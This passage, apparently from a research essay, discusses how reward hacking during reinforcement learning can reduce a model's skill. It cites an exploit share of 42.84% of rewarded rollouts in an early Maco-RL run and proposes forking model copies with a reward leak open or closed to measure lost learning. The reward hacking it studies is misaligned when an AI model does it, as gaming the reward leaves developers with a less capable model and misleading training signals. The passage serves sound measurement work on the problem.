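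A low exploit rate in the finished model wouldn't rule out a loss of skill, because the developer may have removed the habit of exploiting late in training, after the model had missed much of the practice. In Maco-RL's early run, the relevant figure was the share of rewarded rollouts that were exploits, 42.84%, which nobody could have worked out by testing the released model.

Developers are well placed to measure how much less a model learns because of reward hacking. When they discover a leak partway through training, they could make two copies of the model and continue training one with the leak open and the other with it closed. Testing both on new tasks without leaks, taking some care to get genuine attempts from each, would show the effect of further hacking on skill. To measure the gains missed before the discovery, they would need a third copy trained without the leak from the start.
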